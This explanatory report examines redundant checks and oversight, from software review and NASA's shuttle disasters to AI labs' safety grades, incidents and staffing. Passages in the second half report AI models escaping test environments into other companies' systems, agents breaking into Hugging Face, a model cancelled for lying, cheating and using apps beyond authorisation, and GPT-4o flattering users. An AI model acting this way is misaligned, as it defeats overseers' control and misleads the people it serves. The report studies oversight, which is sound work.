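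*Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) examined who had changed each binary in Windows Vista and Windows 7. It classed people who had made less than 5% of a binary's changes as minor contributors. Binaries with more minor contributors had more failures, and binaries where one person had made a large share of the changes had fewer. Leaving minor contributors out of the data made predictions of failures much worse. The extra failures seem to come from people changing code they don't know well.

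*An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found the same relationship in the Firefox browser and the programming tool Eclipse, but its strength depended on how each project organised its development. *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, a replication on four Microsoft products, confirmed the link but noted that a study of open-source software had raised doubts about how general it is.

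Foyzur Rahman and Premkumar Devanbu studied lines of code instead of whole files (reviewed in Aranda 2011, *Ownership, Experience, and Defects*). Lines that programmers later had to fix were more often written by one developer than by several. Experience with the specific file mattered more than general experience. The finding about single developers seems to contradict the whole-file results, but a lone newcomer to a file would count as a minor contributor in the Windows data. Both results are evidence against letting people change unfamiliar code without supervision.

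### Writing code and reviewing it

Most of these studies count contributors, but Raymond's argument is about reviewers. A contributor changes the code and can add a flaw, while a reviewer reads someone else's change and can send it back. Many large projects require a review before accepting a change, so a file can have many contributors and one reviewer, or the reverse.

Adding people to a project can make it safer or more dangerous, depending on whether they contribute or review. Suppose that each contributor to a file has a 5% chance of adding a flaw, and each reviewer catches half of all flaws. Two contributors and one reviewer leave an average of 2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05 flaws in the file. Ten contributors and one reviewer leave 0.25, five times as many. Getting back to 0.05 or below would take four reviewers, if they work independently.

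*An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) analyzed about 159,000 code reviews from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files that more people had reviewed were more likely to contain a security flaw, even after the researchers allowed for file size. But files were less likely to contain one if their reviewers had helped fix security flaws before.

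Developers are likely to ask for more reviews of a change that worries them, just as sicker patients usually see more doctors, so the first result probably doesn't mean that reviewers do harm. The second result is more useful because it compares kinds of reviewer. Knowing what a security flaw looks like may matter more than the number of people looking.

### What each extra checker adds

If checkers work independently, a short calculation shows how much each new one helps. Suppose that each of them catches half of all flaws. One checker misses half, two miss a quarter and three miss an eighth:

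share missed = (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.5³ = 12.5%

Here p is the share of flaws each checker catches and n is the number of checkers. Ten checkers would miss one flaw in a thousand.

Checkers who have the same training, or use the same tests, also tend to miss the same things. A shared blind spot is a flaw that all of them would miss for the same reason. Suppose that 20% of flaws lie in a shared blind spot, and each checker still catches half of all flaws. The checkers must then be catching 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5% of the flaws that they are able to see. Each misses the other 37.5%, so three together miss

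0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375³ = 24%

of all flaws, almost twice as many as before. No number of such checkers can get below 20%.

People may also check less carefully when they know somebody else will look. If one checker working alone catches 50% of flaws, but each of two checkers catches only 30%, the two together catch 1 − 0.7² = 51%, almost the same as one working alone. The table shows the share of flaws that get through in each case.

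| Checkers | Independent | With a 20% shared blind spot | Each relaxes to 30% when not alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 49% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 24% | 34% |
| 5 | 3% | 21% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20% | 3% |

Two checkers catch more flaws than one careful checker who catches 50%, as long as each of the two catches more than about 29%. A 30% drop in effort, as in the largest teams of the typhoon experiment, would take a checker from 50% to 35%, and two such checkers would together catch 58%. The last column probably overstates how many flaws large groups catch, since people may relax more in a group of ten than in a pair.

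The three checkers who together miss 24% of flaws would still miss about 22% with a fourth of the same kind. If the fourth also caught half of all flaws but didn't share the others' blind spot, the team would miss 12%. A fourth checker with different training and different tests therefore helps far more than another colleague from the same group.

In the calculation so far, one objection is enough to stop the work. If the group decides by majority instead, three independent checkers who each catch half of all flaws will stop a flawed product only when at least two of them object. The chance of this is 3 × 0.5³ + 0.5³ = 50%, the same as for one checker.

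A majority rule does reduce false alarms. If each checker wrongly objects to 5% of sound products, letting any one of three stop the work needlessly delays about 14% of them, compared with less than 1% under majority rule. Organisations that find the delays too expensive will be tempted to require a majority, and may not notice that this gives up most of the benefit of having several checkers.

### Guards at nuclear sites and nurses on the ward

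Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, applied this kind of reasoning to nuclear security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He argued that posting more guards at nuclear sites, which seemed an obvious improvement after the attacks of 11 September 2001, could make the sites less secure. Guards may shirk because they expect others to do the work, managers who feel well protected may take more risks, and one of the new guards may be working for thieves.

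The risk of employing an insider grows with every hire. Suppose, for illustration, that one guard in 1,000 would help steal nuclear material. A site with ten guards would have about a 1% chance of employing at least one such person, and a site with 100 guards about a 9.5% chance. An insider can also do more harm than a careless checker who misses things, because the insider can switch off alarms that everyone else relies on.

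Sagan relied on logic and cases, and did not measure how often extra guards have reduced security. He argued that planners can't assume backups are independent, and that they should work out how a new guard might change the behaviour of the existing ones. He did not say that backups are useless.

Hospitals offer more direct evidence, because many require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies of this practice. Only three were of good quality. One found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no difference, and one reported only how often staff followed the rule. Across the studies, staff did between 52% and 97% of the required checks. None of the studies measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

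Most of the studies also didn't describe what the second nurse did. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse gives the answer and asks the second to confirm it, which can lead the second nurse to miss the first nurse's mistake.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports on nurses who were observed giving more than 5,000 doses at a children's hospital. Of the doses that the hospital required nurses to double-check, about 1% received an independent check and more than 90% received a primed one. The study found no significant link between these required checks and the number of errors. Errors were less likely when nurses double-checked a dose that didn't require it. They may have asked a colleague mainly when they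 had a particular doubt, which would give the second nurse something specific to look for.

This evidence shows that a rule requiring two people can produce two signatures without a second check. It doesn't show that independent double-checks fail, because hardly anyone was doing them.

### The *Challenger* launch decision

Sometimes checkers find a flaw and the organisation goes ahead anyway. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the two rubber O-rings meant to seal it had stiffened in the cold.

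The presidential commission under William Rogers that investigated the accident found that engineers had predicted this danger the night before. Thiokol, the company that made the rocket motors, held a teleconference with NASA for more than 30 engineers and managers. Its engineers recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the coldest temperature at which the rings had flown. The forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately. A Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Four managers then approved the launch, although their engineers had not changed their minds.

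The managers relied partly on a backup seal, writing in their approval that "if the primary seal does not seat, the secondary seal will seat". But both seals were made of the same material and sat in the same joint at the same temperature, so the cold that weakened one also weakened the other. NASA had formally stopped treating the second seal as a dependable backup in 1982.

More people on the call would probably not have helped, because the engineers had already found the problem but had no power to stop the launch. The managers on the call did not pass the original recommendation on to the NASA officials who made the final decision. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known about it. It also found that nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the teleconference.

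NASA had still not learned this by January 2003, when a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. *Columbia* broke up on its return, killing another seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported later that year that engineers had been expected to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. The safety staff also got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. NASA had many thousands of employees and contractors, but it lacked an independent check with the authority to say no.

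### Organisations that rarely fail

Some large organisations behave differently. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work every day and have very few serious accidents. The researchers spent time with air traffic controllers, the operators of a power network and the crews of two US Navy aircraft carriers.

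*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, describes how an aircraft carrier's crew lands planes on a moving deck. Many people follow each landing over several radio and telephone channels at once, and they constantly correct one another. Even the most junior sailor on deck may stop flight operations without asking a superior, and must do so if they see a danger. Officers may question the decision afterwards, but they don't punish false alarms, and they often praise sailors who were right.

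This answers several of Sagan's objections. Sailors have less reason to shirk when each has a particular thing to watch, and a warning doesn't need majority support. The crew accepts that some warnings will be false alarms. On a quiet day the same ship runs on ordinary military hierarchy, so the ability to overrule a superior doesn't require a small or informal organisation.

The Columbia board used this research in its criticism of NASA. It pointed to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, set up after the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. Under that programme, the managers responsible for cost and schedule can't waive a safety requirement by themselves. The Navy had not lost a submarine certified under the programme by the time the board reported. The board recommended that NASA set up a similar technical authority, funded separately from the shuttle programme.

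Sagan had examined the Berkeley group's ideas in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. The military had discipline, money and many layers of backup, as the theory recommends, but it still came closer to disaster than outsiders knew. Some of the danger came from the backups. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its radar station at Thule in Greenland so that the crew could confirm whether an enemy had destroyed the station. In January 1968 the bomber on duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the station with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the station, commanders might have lost contact with both at once and concluded that an attack had begun.

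The Berkeley researchers also chose organisations that had already succeeded, so their work can't show how many others followed the same practices and failed. It does show that large groups can keep checks effective for years, but they seem to need clear individual duties, the authority to stop the work, and protection for people who turn out to be wrong.

They also need practice. A carrier's crew lands aircraft thousands of times and can learn from small mistakes before a large one happens. *Challenger*'s last flight was only the shuttle programme's 25th, and an AI lab that trains a new kind of model may have no earlier case to learn from.

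## How well have AI labs of different sizes checked themselves?

AI labs publish much less about their failures than NASA had to after *Challenger*, so outsiders know less about how well the labs check their own work. The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies.

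The indicators cover six areas: how a company assesses risks, the harm its products do now, its written safety framework, its plans for AI that could threaten humanity, its governance, and how much it tells outsiders. Reviewers graded the areas they knew best. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

### Grades and staff numbers

The table sets the results beside rough staff numbers from company statements and press reports, some of them more than a year old.

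| Company | Grade | Score | Staff | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Thousands | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Thousands | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Thousands, in a much larger company | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Tens of thousands in the whole company | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Under 1,000 in mid-2025 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Over 100,000 in the whole group | No |
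| xAI | F | 0.65 | Over 1,000 in 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Under 200 in early 2025 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Hundreds in 2025 | No |

DeepSeek and Mistral have the smallest staffs and the lowest scores. Among the other seven, headcount is a poor predictor of score. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai scored within 0.01 of each other, though Alibaba Cloud belongs to a group with more than 100 times as many employees as Z.ai. Meta scored half as high as Anthropic, a far smaller company.

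Compute matches the ranking better. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used the most compute at the end of 2025 and have the three highest scores. Meta is fourth in both, while xAI (now SpaceXAI) is fifth in compute and seventh in score. Labs with the strongest models may face the most pressure to test them, and they can also best afford the testing.

Letter grades make some gaps between labs look wider than they are. The institute seems to round down, because Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+ although a B- is worth 2.7. xAI got an F with a score only 0.05 below the value of a D-. Its score is closer to that of Alibaba Cloud, which got a D-, than OpenAI's is to Google DeepMind's, though both of those labs got a C.

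### What the reviewers could see

The reviewers worked mainly from what companies publish, such as safety frameworks and test results, and used news reports and a 35-question survey to fill the gaps. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the five companies that answered got the five highest scores. If answering had nothing to do with rank, there would be a 1 in 126 chance of this, although Z.ai only narrowly beat Alibaba Cloud to fifth place.

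Careful companies may be more willing to answer the survey, but answering may also raise a grade by telling reviewers about practices they couldn't otherwise see. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. But the reviewers had other reasons for marking it down, since they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure that connects a worrying test result to a release decision.

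Writing these documents takes staff time, which is harder for a small lab to spare. If the work took ten full-time people, to use a hypothetical figure, that would be 5% of a lab of 200 but 0.2% of a lab of 5,000. The Future of Life Institute deliberately holds every company to the same standard regardless of size. This is reasonable, because a model's danger doesn't depend on how many people built it. But it means that a small lab that tests carefully and writes little down will get much the same grade as one that hardly tests at all.

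The institute admits that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, and it has to assume that their official reports are true. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025), which presented the previous edition, attributed the gap between the top three companies and the rest partly to limited disclosure.

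One test for this bias is to leave out the area that grades companies on what they tell outsiders. Averaging the letter grades for the other five areas moves Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai but otherwise leaves the order unchanged. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on that area alone, but published documents also count in most of the others.

The current harms grades depend least on companies' own documents, because reviewers could look at how models did on public safety tests. Anthropic came first with a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C-, Meta and DeepSeek got a D-, and xAI and Mistral failed. So the advantage of the large American labs shrinks when reviewers can examine the product. The comparison is rough, because this area also covers privacy, military work and how companies respond to incidents.

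Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports a different complaint from Mistral, that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers add the safety controls they need. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have also released the weights of leading models. A bias against open models would therefore hurt many of the same companies as a bias against small developers, and nine companies are too few to tell the two biases apart.

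Axios also points out that several reviewers are prominent critics of how companies are handling advanced AI. That may have lowered all the grades, but it doesn't easily explain the order in which the companies ranked.

The institute judged OpenAI the best of the nine at assessing risk, based on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had got out of test environments and into other companies' systems while some of the usual safeguards were off (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). The companies had earned their high grades for the tests they published, which are weak evidence of how safely they run unreleased models. The institute had advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using a model widely inside the company before doing so, rather than afterwards.

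### Four failures in 2025

Grades also don't show how a check fails in a specific case. Four failures in 2025 give some idea, and three of them happened at companies with smaller staffs than OpenAI's.

In January, days after DeepSeek released R1, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open one of DeepSeek's databases without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys. The researchers found it within minutes by looking through the company's public web addresses. The oldest entries dated from 6 January, so the database may have been open for about three weeks. According to Wiz, DeepSeek closed it within an hour of the warning.

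DeepSeek never published its own account, so outsiders don't know whether anyone there was responsible for looking for such openings. Preventing this failure didn't require a large safety department, since one security engineer running the same search every week would probably have found the opening.

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about unrelated subjects. Users noticed and shared the replies. xAI explained that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before each reply, at about 3:15 that morning. The change broke company policy, and whoever made it had got round the code review that was supposed to catch it.

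Something similar had happened in February. An employee changed the prompt without asking anyone, according to one of xAI's co-founders, and Grok then ignored sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May incident, xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, publish its prompts, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

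Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler. xAI said that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had reactivated old code that made Grok echo the views in users' posts, including extremist ones. Staff saw bad replies the next morning and switched off Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 p.m., 16 hours after the update went live. The new monitoring team either missed the problem overnight or could not act on it. Testing the update on a few extremist posts would probably have exposed the fault before release.

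OpenAI's failure came between xAI's first two. On 24 April 2025 the company began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they described harmful plans or delusions. OpenAI later said that several changes in the update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

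OpenAI had checked the update in several ways. Its automated tests looked good, and most users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said before launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that measured sycophancy. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

Complaints spread over the weekend. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

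| Failure | Who noticed | How long it lasted | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's open database, January 2025 | Outside security researchers | Up to about three weeks | Nobody found the opening from inside |
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Some testers before launch, then users | About five days | OpenAI launched despite testers' doubts |
| Grok's political replies, May 2025 | Users | Less than a day | Somebody got round code review |
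| Grok's extremist replies, July 2025 | Users and xAI staff | 16 hours | Testing before the update and monitoring after it |

At the companies with smaller staffs, a basic check was missing or somebody avoided it. At OpenAI the testers noticed the problem, as the engineers did before the *Challenger* launch, but they had no power to stop the release. Hiring more testers would not have helped much if favourable numbers could still outweigh their objections. OpenAI seems to have accepted this, since it later said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when they are hard to measure.

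OpenAI also took longer than xAI to undo its mistake, but its mistake was harder to see. Grok's replies were public and shocking, while ChatGPT's flattery happened in private conversations and many users enjoyed it. Four incidents can't show which kind of lab fails more often. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users who could notice a fault, while a small lab's faults may go unreported because few people use its products.

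Large labs can lack checks as well as overrule them. OpenAI, one of the largest labs in the world, admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools. It had concentrated on the runs it considered most dangerous.

### Checks that stopped work

The same document confirms that OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold longer and restarted on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place.

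On 7 August OpenAI also concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It told the US government that it would delay the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason. OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections on 3 September, less than a month later.

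By 18 August OpenAI had also changed how it responds when its monitoring finds a problem. Software inspects a model's internal activity at every token the model produces and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

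Under this rule, the people who want to continue have to show that doing so is safe, as the Columbia board had wanted at NASA. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A small lab would pay a similar percentage, since the cost grows with the amount of work, but it would have fewer people to design the monitoring system.

The pause is only partly a success for internal oversight, because it came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A better example came in September, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests raised doubts about whether the model would stay within authorised limits and report truthfully what it had done. OpenAI confirmed this, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels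 GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help.

Here the checkers found a problem before release and OpenAI gave up a product because of it, but this depended on its leaders agreeing with the test results. In July, the Future of Life Institute had recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews risks. The institute also could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Even the companies with the best grades had not shown that they have an independent check with the authority to stop a release.

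Successful checks are also harder to count than failures. Outsiders heard about GPT-6.1 Astra because newspapers were already following OpenAI's release plans. If a lab of 100 people quietly cancelled a dangerous model, probably nobody else would know. Large labs therefore get credit for caution that small labs may also have shown, and blame for pressures that may also exist elsewhere.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic changed its pledge in February 2026. These four companies also have the highest scores. The overlap partly reflects how much they had published, since Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had no published safety framework to weaken.

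### Pressure on the people who check

A check also depends on whether the people doing it feel able to object. In 2026 the best-documented disputes about this were at OpenAI.

The first concerned its preparedness team, whose job was to judge whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways to contain them. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had shut the team down at the end of July. A company spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

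The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Both describe senior staff responsible for separate subjects, such as biological risks and hacking. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, while the *Financial Times* describes them as working within existing teams. Constantin objects that no single team now looks at all the risks together. A danger that combined two subjects could then be missed because each specialist thought the other was handling it. But specialists who work alongside the researchers may hear about problems sooner. Their independence depends on who can overrule them, which is unclear from the public accounts.

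Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes later reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. A company has good reason to protect secrets that could help competitors or attackers, and a safety researcher can break a legitimate rule. Outsiders can't judge the case from these reports, but whoever is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about what they say. Officers on aircraft carriers avoid this effect by not punishing false alarms.

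Meta employees, like those at OpenAI, may hesitate to object. The Future of Life Institute rated the text of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but found that Meta undermined the policy by enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of the company.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in early October and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. Robinson argued that the company hurried from one launch to the next and left too little time for care, but did not blame colleagues, who "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson had led the reports for 12 launches in three and a half years.

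The essay mainly criticizes learning by trial and error, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Robinson wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. The essay argues that AI companies should instead copy nuclear power stations, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

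A serious argument for iterative deployment is that nobody can predict every fault in a new kind of system. Aircraft carrier crews also learn from small mistakes. The approach works as long as small failures come before large ones and the company can reverse them. The GPT-4o update met both conditions, and OpenAI restored the old version within days. A model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws may not meet them, because restoring the old version doesn't undo a break-in.

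Extra layers of checking help only if they don't share a weakness, and a launch deadline puts pressure on all of them at once. Robinson's call for slower planning may therefore matter more than the call for extra layers. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage.

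Others share Robinson's worry about haste. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Researchers and other employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow more work on security, and might hold back again even at a cost.

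Most of these people spoke anonymously, so readers can't tell how typical they are of companies with thousands of employees. Reports from inside the small labs are much rarer, but their staff may be just as worried. In a lab of 43 people, such as Discovery Loop, colleagues could quickly work out who had spoken to a journalist.

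## How many people does internal oversight take?

A lab of 43 people also has few to spare for checking its own work. How many it needs depends on what oversight involves, which the labs' own policies describe in broadly similar terms. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies, which cover tests for severe risks, information security, safeguards on release, and accountability. One of the twelve is Magic, a coding start-up that had about two dozen employees in 2024, so a small staff can write a policy, but carrying it out takes more people.

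### The jobs and who does them

Many companies outside AI divide internal oversight into three "lines of defence". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts this model to AI companies. The first line is the managers who run research and products, who are responsible for the risks they create. The second is the risk and legal staff, who help and challenge those managers. The third is internal audit, a team that checks whether the other two lines are working and reports to the board of directors instead of the executives.

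The table combines the three lines with the labs' policies.

| Job | What the people do | What makes the job grow |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Find out whether the model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, for example | Number of risk areas and new models |
| Alignment tests | Look for deception and other behaviour the developers did not intend | Number of new models |
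| Security of model weights | Stop outsiders and employees from stealing the numbers that make up the model | Value of the model to a thief |
| Monitoring of use | Look for misuse by customers and bad behaviour by the lab's own agents | Amount of use |
| Incident response | Restrict the model, or restore an older version, at any hour | Very little |
| Risk officer | Weigh the evidence and refuse a release if necessary | Very little |
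| Internal audit | Check the other six jobs and tell the board | Size and complexity of the company |

Few labs have shown that they fill the last two posts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders overrule the Safety Advisory Group, although a board committee oversees their decisions. The Future of Life Institute advised Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and set up an independent audit. Schuett found in 2022 that medium-sized research labs usually had neither a risk team nor an internal audit team, while most big technology companies had both but rarely used them to examine AI's risks to society.

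### Which jobs cost the same at any size

A lab needs several specialists to test for dangerous capabilities, even if it has one model and no customers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, among other risks, and someone who understands pathogens can't necessarily judge an attack on a computer network.

Monitoring is the clearest example of oversight work that grows with the number of agents a lab runs. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read only about 50 of them. Spending ten minutes on every flagged transcript would take almost 17,000 hours a week, or more than 400 full-time reviewers. A lab running a hundredth as many agents might need four.

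Some jobs also have to go to separate people, even if each job takes little work. A researcher can't independently test a model they built. A risk officer who also runs the research division has a reason to approve its models, and an auditor can't independently judge a test they designed. A lab therefore needs builders, testers, someone to decide whether to approve models and someone to audit, with nobody in more than one of these roles.

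Small labs will find the audit role hardest to separate from the work under review. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that a company recruiting auditors from its technical or safety teams risks having them examine controls they recently helped design, unless it makes them wait first. In a lab of 30, almost everyone will have helped design those controls. At a lab of any size, auditors can also lack independence if they report to a board that the founders control, because they still answer to the people whose work they review.

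### One post around the clock

Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or 8,736 hours a year. Suppose that each employee works 40 hours a week and is away for six weeks a year because of holidays, illness and training. Each then works 46 × 40 = 1,840 hours, and the post needs

8,736 / 1,840 = 4.7

people, or about five. That is a sixth of a 30-person lab and a tenth of one percent of a 5,000-person lab.

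A lab can avoid most of this staffing by letting the person on duty sleep until an alarm wakes them. This is reasonable if the software raises the right alarms and the person can act within minutes. OpenAI's rule is to pause work unless staff can rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes, which leaves little time to wake up, log in and understand what happened. Promising to staff a post doesn't guarantee a quick response either. xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring before Grok posted extremist replies for 16 hours.

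### The full list for a small lab and a large one

The next table extends the calculation to all seven jobs, for a lab with one frontier model. Every figure is an assumption except the three auditors in the full version. That number comes from *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), which suggests that most labs start with a chief audit executive and two full-time staff, then grow to three to five staff over two years.

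| Job | Full version | Lean version | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | 8 | 4 | Four risk areas, with two people each or one |
| Alignment tests | 4 | 2 | |
| Security of model weights | 9 | 3 | Four engineers and a post filled around the clock, or three engineers |
| Monitoring of use | 7 | 2 | Two engineers and a post filled around the clock, or two engineers |
| Incident response | 1 | 0 | A full-time commander, or a rota shared by the testers and engineers |
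| Risk officer | 2 | 1 | With or without a deputy |
| Internal audit | 3 | 1 | |
| Total | 34 | 13 | |
| Share of a 30-person lab | 113% | 43% | |
| Share of a 300-person lab | 11% | 4% | |
| Share of a 5,000-person lab | 0.7% | 0.3% | |

On these assumptions, a lab of 30 couldn't staff the full version even if everyone worked on oversight. It could staff the lean version, but only 17 people would be left for everything else. A lab of 300 could staff the full version, though the expense would be large enough for its investors to notice.

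The lean version is also fragile. If the only specialist in biological risks is on holiday, the lab has to delay its release or skip the test. The 11 testers and engineers share the rota, so each is on call about one week in 11 and has to deal with theft, misuse and misbehaving agents during that week. A lone auditor can't follow Schuett's advice to put at least two people on each audit.

The full version's three auditors would also be busy. Schuett expects an audit to take two to four weeks. If each audit took four weeks and all three people worked on it together, they could finish about 11 a year, enough to examine each of the other six jobs nearly twice. Gomez and colleagues say annual audits are usual for high-risk areas in other industries, but point out that AI companies change faster. Their example is Anthropic, which doubled its workforce to 1,300 in 2025.

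A 5,000-person lab would need more than 34 people because it has more models and far more users. If it needed ten times as many people for the first five jobs and the same number of risk officers and auditors, the total would be 29 × 10 + 5 = 295 people, or about 6% of its staff. The first five jobs would have to take about 19 times as many people for the large lab's share to match the 11% at the lab of 300.

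A small lab can reduce the cost of internal audit by outsourcing part of it. Gomez and colleagues compare an in-house team, which has a higher fixed cost and takes longer to set up, with an outside provider, which a lab can hire quickly but has to trust with its secrets. They favour having a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists when necessary. The British bank Monzo outsourced its audit in 2018, then shared the work with an outside provider, and did most of it in-house by 2024.

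The cheapest kind of audit examines who makes decisions and what information they have, mostly through interviews and documents. It could suit a small lab but might miss technical faults. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented procedures for handling security risks but failed to fix a known software flaw that attackers exploited in 2017.

### What accountants, fraud examiners and nuclear regulators found

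Nobody has measured how oversight staffing varies with size among AI labs, but accountants have studied a similar problem. Since the early 2000s, US law has required listed companies to disclose serious faults in their controls over financial reporting. Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007), in *Determinants of Weaknesses in Internal Control over Financial Reporting*, examined 779 companies that disclosed such faults between 2002 and 2005. They tended to be smaller, younger and financially weaker than other companies, and to be growing quickly or restructuring.

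Companies with problems throughout the organisation were the small, young and weak ones, while those with problems in particular accounts were often healthy but had complicated and rapidly changing businesses. The record of AI labs is similar. DeepSeek left a database open to anyone, while OpenAI's extensive monitoring missed some of its training runs.

Fixed costs may explain part of the pattern. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that listed companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 at companies worth more than $1 billion. A basic rule of accounting also requires different people to approve, make and record a payment, which is difficult in an office of two.

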